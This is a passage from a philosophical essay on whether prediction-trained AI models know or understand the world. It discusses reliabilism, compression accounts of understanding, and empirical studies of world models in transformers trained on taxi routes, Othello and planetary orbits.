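The problem arises because Moss doesn't take a 50% degree of belief to be a belief *about* frequencies or chances. But a model could also have more ordinary beliefs, which are about frequencies or chances. "This coin lands heads 70% of the time" is true or false, and if it is true, it remains true after a toss lands tails. If something in the model represents this frequency, the model could know it without any new theory of knowledge. Kim and Kang (2024), however, argue in *A Theory of Machine Learning* that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it. They deny that calculating the true probabilities correctly, or converging on them, is the same as learning them. If they are right, an engineer could prove that a model's forecasts will approach the coin's true frequency without proving that the model learns that frequency.

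### Knowledge from a reliable process

Reliabilism, which Goldman did much to develop, holds in its simplest form that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. The believer doesn't have to be able to describe or defend the process, which makes it easier for a machine to qualify as knowing something. If AlphaZero has beliefs about which moves are best, and its training has made them reliable, on this view it can know which move is best without being able to say why.

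This simple form wrongly counts the lottery player as knowing that the ticket lost. The player's inference from the odds is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, which is surely reliable. If the reliabilist requires greater reliability, Marta won't know from the lamp that the heater is on. A better response is to require that a belief be connected to the particular fact it is about, a connection the lottery player lacked. The lamp provides one, because it normally goes out when the heater does. With this addition, reliabilism no longer counts a model that simply repeats an average as knowing, however low its loss.

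Reliabilists also have to say where a process must be reliable. The *CoinRun* agent's way of finding coins was very reliable in the training levels but unreliable once the researchers moved the coin. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which levels matter, so it leaves open the question that Nagel's close states were supposed to answer.

### Whether these machines learn anything

The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argue, as Nagel reports, that reinforcement-learning agents don't literally learn. They hold that learning means gaining knowledge, and that knowledge is true belief that the subject can explicitly justify. Reinforcement-learning agents can't produce such justifications. Their standard is based on a mathematics student who shows that she has learned a theorem by proving it.

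Buckner replies that by this standard children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. He thinks that Bringsjord and colleagues have reserved the word "real" for a special kind of learning, typical of mathematics lessons. He warns that critics who use words like "real" and "genuine" this way can raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. He adds that there is evidence that even in mathematics, students rely more on perception and pattern-matching than one might expect.

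Bringsjord could answer that walking and talking are skills, and that his argument concerns knowledge of facts. But that answer doesn't cover recognising objects. A two-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows that there is a dog there, though she can't give an explicit justification. Requiring one is especially hard to combine with the view that knowledge satisfies curiosity, since an infant who looks into a box would then never satisfy hers. There are still good reasons to want a machine to justify its answers. A *CoinRun* agent that could give its reasons might have revealed that it was relying on the coin's position before anyone moved the coin.

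In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have knowledge, along with beliefs, desires and intentions. They reason from what these systems do rather than how they compute. ChatGPT answers questions, they say, and answering questions implies knowledge. This is plausible for a system that answers correctly across a subject, but a single correct answer proves little, since a person can answer by guessing.

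Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc take the opposite view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hold that language models complete patterns in text and don't form beliefs or models of the world. Even if their argument works, it doesn't apply directly to the greenhouse agent, whose world model makes forecasts about plants and corrects them against the readings on the scales. A language model, by contrast, is initially trained to predict text people have written, so if most of them repeat the same mistake, the model can lower its loss by learning to repeat it too.

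## Whether a model that predicts better comes to understand

A student who understands a proof doesn't need to memorise it, because she can work out most of the steps from the main idea and a few rules. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), argues that understanding is having a short description of this kind, from which one can generate a lot of useful information. Log loss measures how many bits it takes to write data down using a model's predictions, so lowering it compresses the data further. If Wilkenfeld is right, and if people who wonder why or how something happens want to understand it, then lowering prediction loss looks like a good way to give a machine the understanding they want.

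A file compression program gives shorter codes to outcomes it forecasts with higher probability. If it gives an outcome probability q, the best code is about −log₂ q bits long, which is the log loss in bits. With a forecast of 50% heads, reporting a thousand tosses of the bent coin takes 1,000 bits. With the correct forecast of 70%, it takes about 881. Training that lowers the average log loss therefore shortens the message.

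On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more information about it that is useful in the context, from a shorter and accurate description. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof for an exam. If that student had forgotten a step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have worked out the missing step.

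### A table, a law and an ellipse

Suppose an astronomer has recorded the position of a planet orbiting a star once a week for 1,000 weeks, as two coordinates of 20 bits each. A table of these positions takes 40,000 bits. According to Newton, the star pulls the planet with a force that falls with the square of the distance. The astronomer can use this law to calculate all the later positions from the star's mass and the planet's first position and velocity. Writing out the law and these numbers might take 2,000 bits.

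The table and the law both reproduce those 1,000 weeks of records perfectly, so each has a loss of zero on them. But if a comet appears, only the law can forecast its path, using its position and velocity.

Wilkenfeld can explain the difference because he also counts the length of the description. He uses a measure called *minimum description length*, which selects the hypothesis with the lowest total:

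total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data, given the hypothesis

Prediction loss on the recorded data is only the last term. It is zero for both the table and the law, but the table is twenty times as long.

We can also account for how quickly a model learns without measuring the length of the finished model. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each outcome using the current model's predictions, and then both models train on that outcome. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses on outcomes the model hadn't yet trained on, so a model that learns quickly needs a shorter message. At the lever, a prediction-error bonus rewarded the agent more for learning slowly, and slower learning makes this message longer. Schmidhuber's later proposal to reward *compression progress*, the amount by which learning shortens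 the description, fits Wilkenfeld's view much better.

Compression doesn't always favour the deeper theory, though. Before Newton, Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, with the planet moving faster when it is closer to the Sun. For a single planet, this description is about as short as Newton's law and predicts about as well. Newton's law has the advantage when a theory must also cover falling apples, tides, and a planet that a passing star has pulled off its ellipse.

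Wilkenfeld accepts a similar consequence of his view. He considers 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve. He says that a complicated curve that describes the points more compactly gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those points, while the simple curve is better for understanding their place in the wider world. So a model can compress its training data very well and still have a description that is wrong for anything beyond that data.

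Wilkenfeld also limits his account of understanding to persons. A computer could shorten a proof by exploiting repeated symbols, without helping anyone understand it. This doesn't worry him, because people hardly ever compress proofs that way. But a world model might, so we can't assume that it understands better whenever its description gets shorter.

### Compression and dependence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén defines understanding a phenomenon as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it belongs to. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better the person understands the phenomenon.

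A greenhouse heater with an indicator lamp shows how this differs from compression. The lamp is almost always lit when the heater is on and dark when it is off. One model could record how often the heater is on and how the lamp depends on the heater. Another could record how often the lamp is lit and how the heater depends on the lamp. Both give the same probability to every combination of lamp and heater, so they have the same loss and compress the readings equally well. But the second model wrongly implies that unscrewing the bulb would probably turn off the heater.

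As a defender of compression can point out, the correct model would compress the readings better if they included some days when Marta had unscrewed the bulb. Low loss is therefore evidence of understanding only if the data include the right interventions. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two views by proposing that what a person understands has the form of a graph (a network of connected points) that she can compress. To understand, a good predictor would then need a short description of the right network.

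### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such a network in models that predict taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

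The models did very well on the usual tests. The direction they ranked highest was nearly always legal. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of trips that weren't in its training data.

The researchers then compared different routes that reached the same corner and had the same final destination. The streets ahead don't depend on how the driver got to the corner, so a model with a map should allow the same continuations after either route. The shortest-route model did so only 10% of the time, the traffic model 5% and the wandering model 50%.

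This matters when something goes wrong on the way. When the researchers replaced about one direction in a hundred with a random legal one, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The street map they drew from the wandering model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

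The test put the shortest-route model at a disadvantage, because the researchers reached each corner by a random route and that model had trained only on efficient ones. But the model trained on random routes still failed half the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain how a model can nearly always be right about the next move without representing the state of the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program always gives each column a probability of one in seven. The program keeps no record of the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its log loss is also close to the lowest possible. It can predict an illegal move only once a column is full, because it still gives that column a probability of one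 in seven.

The researchers also prove that a model exactly right about which moves are possible in every position would have recovered the whole structure. Real models are only nearly right, and a model with a very small average error can still fail to represent much of the structure.

### Othello boards

Some models seem to keep track of a game board. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top-ranked move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions.

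Li and colleagues then trained a small additional network, called a *probe*, to infer what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, which showed that the information was present, though the model might not have used it. So they altered the internal activity to change the probe's output to a different disc on some square, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence that the model uses its representation of the board.

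Vafa and colleagues confirmed the result with their own test. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, the model trained on random games allowed the same continuations 98% of the time. A model that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0%. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal one, the random-games model still completed a legal game 97% of the time, while the championship model did so 5% of the time.

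*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as working out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few patterns of discs. Enough of these rules can produce the right board almost every time, but together they describe Othello at much greater length than the rules of the game do. By Wilkenfeld's measure, a model that works this way would understand Othello less well than a beginner who has learned the rules and can apply them.

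### Orbits without gravity

A person who understands planetary motion can use it to answer questions that aren't about where a planet will be next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a good predictor can do the same. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. Its forecasts for solar systems it hadn't seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a forecast accounts for, and 1 is the maximum.)

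The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them, so a model that already worked in those terms should have needed few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They also repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas. In one of them, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, and distance made no difference. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law each time.

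These formulas probably aren't laws that the model had discovered. A search program will return some formula for almost any set of answers, and this one returned a different formula each time, which suggests that there was no single law in the model to find.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never fully learned this, and in its internal representation a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds of points. A model that can't represent distances properly is unlikely to find a law about them.

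Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to them in training so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. Probes showed that this changed what it represented:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
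| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model represented Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly when it was given a long record of positions, and Newton's forces when it was given only two. The models with longer records made better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen one that represented ellipses rather than forces.

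They conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They also speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism will work in situations very different from its training data.

Their success in recovering forces depended heavily on their choice to give the model only two of the planet's positions. In their simulations the star's mass never changed, so the force depended only on where the planet was. To forecast accurately from two positions, a model has to continue the line through them and then bend it by an amount that depends on the force, and such a short record left it little else to learn. Someone who didn't already know the form of Newton's law would have had less reason to use only two positions, especially since longer records gave better forecasts.

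The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also limits what we can conclude from Othello. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board and trained several kinds of model on a few examples. A model that used the board to learn this task should have given the same answer for any two sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for one that had not. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

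The trained models tended to treat boards alike if the same next moves were legal on them. When the researchers had one model reconstruct whole boards, the boards it produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Such a model keeps enough information about the board to predict the next move, which is all its training rewarded. So a model can represent a board well enough for one task and still make little use of that representation in learning another.

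### Whether acting helps

All of these models learned from records that someone else had chosen. A curious agent chooses what to observe, and the results from Manhattan suggest that this could help. The model trained on random routes recovered more of the map than the models trained on efficient routes, probably because random routes include streets that efficient routes avoid. It also had far more data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic model had 31 million routes and was no better than the shortest-route model at recognising that two routes had reached the same corner.

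Acting can also reveal what depends on what. An agent that unscrews the bulb finds out that the heater stays on, which it might never learn from watching. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that some agents can't succeed without causal knowledge of this kind.

In their set-up, an agent makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on other variables that affect one another. Someone interferes with those variables, for instance by fixing one at a certain value, and tells the agent. Richens and Everitt show that if the agent's decisions are nearly the best possible after every such interference, we can use them to construct an approximately correct model of what causes what among the variables that matter to its payoff. We change the interference gradually and note when the agent switches from one decision to another. These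 switching points let us calculate the probabilities on which its decisions depend.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The best decision must vary with the circumstances, since otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. The agent must also cope with a very wide range of interventions. Finally, its decision must not change the other variables that affect its payoff, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes the soil by watering plants.

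In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, David Abel and colleagues consider agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume that the number of situations is finite, that the agent fully observes the situation it is in, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. If the agent can achieve a wide range of many-step goals nearly as reliably as possible, one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

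To see how, suppose we offer the greenhouse agent a choice of two goals. Both involve shading a pot 100 times. The agent achieves the first goal if the leaves cool at most 60 times, and the second if they cool more than 60 times. If it reliably picks the easier goal, its choice shows whether the probability of cooling is below or above roughly 60%. By varying the threshold of 60, we could find the probability more exactly, and more repetitions would give a better estimate. The researchers also show that the result fails for agents that can only pursue goals one step ahead.

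These theorems are about competence across many conditions or goals, which low prediction loss doesn't guarantee. They don't apply to the 2017 agent, which learned to find one vest in one maze. Plan2Explore comes closer because it learned 20 control tasks, but that is still far fewer than all the goals its surroundings allow.

The 2025 theorem also guarantees less than Dellsén requires, because a model of what each action leads to needn't show how the parts of a situation depend on one another. The greenhouse agent could know exactly how shading a pot affects leaf temperature and plant growth without representing whether the plant grows more slowly because it is cooler or because it gets less light.

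### Grasping and explaining

Even if an agent contains an accurate causal model, one could object that it doesn't *grasp* the model, any more than a textbook grasps what is printed in it. Wilkenfeld reports that for Alison Hills, understanding requires abilities such as constructing and following an explanation, and that for Henk de Regt, it requires the ability to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences. Wilkenfeld himself thinks that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program understands very little. A policy that gets forecasts from a separate world model may be in much the same position.

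This objection is weaker when applied to the whole agent. An agent that works out what would happen in an unfamiliar case, and acts on the result, does something a textbook can't. It meets at least part of de Regt's requirement.

The ability to explain is a less useful test of understanding in machines. A language model may produce a good explanation because its training data contained many similar ones. The test can also miss understanding in people, since a mechanic may see immediately why an engine has stalled but be bad at putting it into words.

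Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), propose looking for signs of understanding in a model's internal workings. They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and argue that language models contain structures that serve a similar function. At the simplest level, a model links the many forms in which one thing appears. At a higher level, it links things into facts and tracks them as they change, as the Othello model does with its discs. They call it *principled understanding* when a model stops relying on separate memorised facts and uses a single mechanism that connects them.

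*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes this change in a small transformer. The researchers trained it to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using less than a third of the possible sums. It soon memorised those sums, so its loss on them was very low, but its loss on the others was high. After much more training, its loss on the others dropped sharply too. The researchers found that it now represented numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method that works for every sum. During training they had penalised large weights in the network, which favoured the general method over stored answers. This penalty played roughly the same role as the length of the hypothesis in Wilkenfeld's measure.

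This is a good answer to the charge that such models can only memorise. But Beckmann and Queloz point out that language models often have several mechanisms working on the same task in parallel, which they consider very different from human understanding. If researchers find a general mechanism in a model, they still have to check that the model's answers depend on that mechanism and not on a shortcut.

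### Testing the greenhouse agent

Suppose the greenhouse agent forecasts tomorrow's readings almost perfectly, even on days it never trained on. It may have learned only that plants get heavier at a certain rate in a certain light, or it may represent what the leaves take in and what they build from it. Its engineers can't find out which by testing it on more ordinary days.

Researchers could bring a plant to the same condition in two different ways and see whether the model's forecasts agree. They could alter the part of the model that seems to represent light and see whether the forecasts change as they would if the light had changed. They could also give the model a few examples of something new, such as how much water a leaf loses, and see whether it learns faster than an untrained model and extends the examples correctly. The model would need to do well on all three tests, because a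 model that does well on the first two may still do poorly on the third. One Othello model handled different routes to the same board and changes to its internal representation of the board, but a similar model made poor use of the board in a new task.

For a harder test, based on Marta's original question, the engineers could seal the pot and its plant in a large glass jar, put the jar in the sun, and weigh the whole thing every day. The plant would keep growing for a while on the carbon dioxide in the jar, but the total weight would stay the same, because everything the leaves took in was already being weighed. A model that had only learned that plants in sunlight get heavier would forecast a rising weight. A model that represented the air as the source of the plant's material could forecast no change, as long as it could detect that the jar was sealed. The engineers would have to keep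 sealed jars out of its training data, or it might only have learned that the weight doesn't change when there is a jar on the scales.
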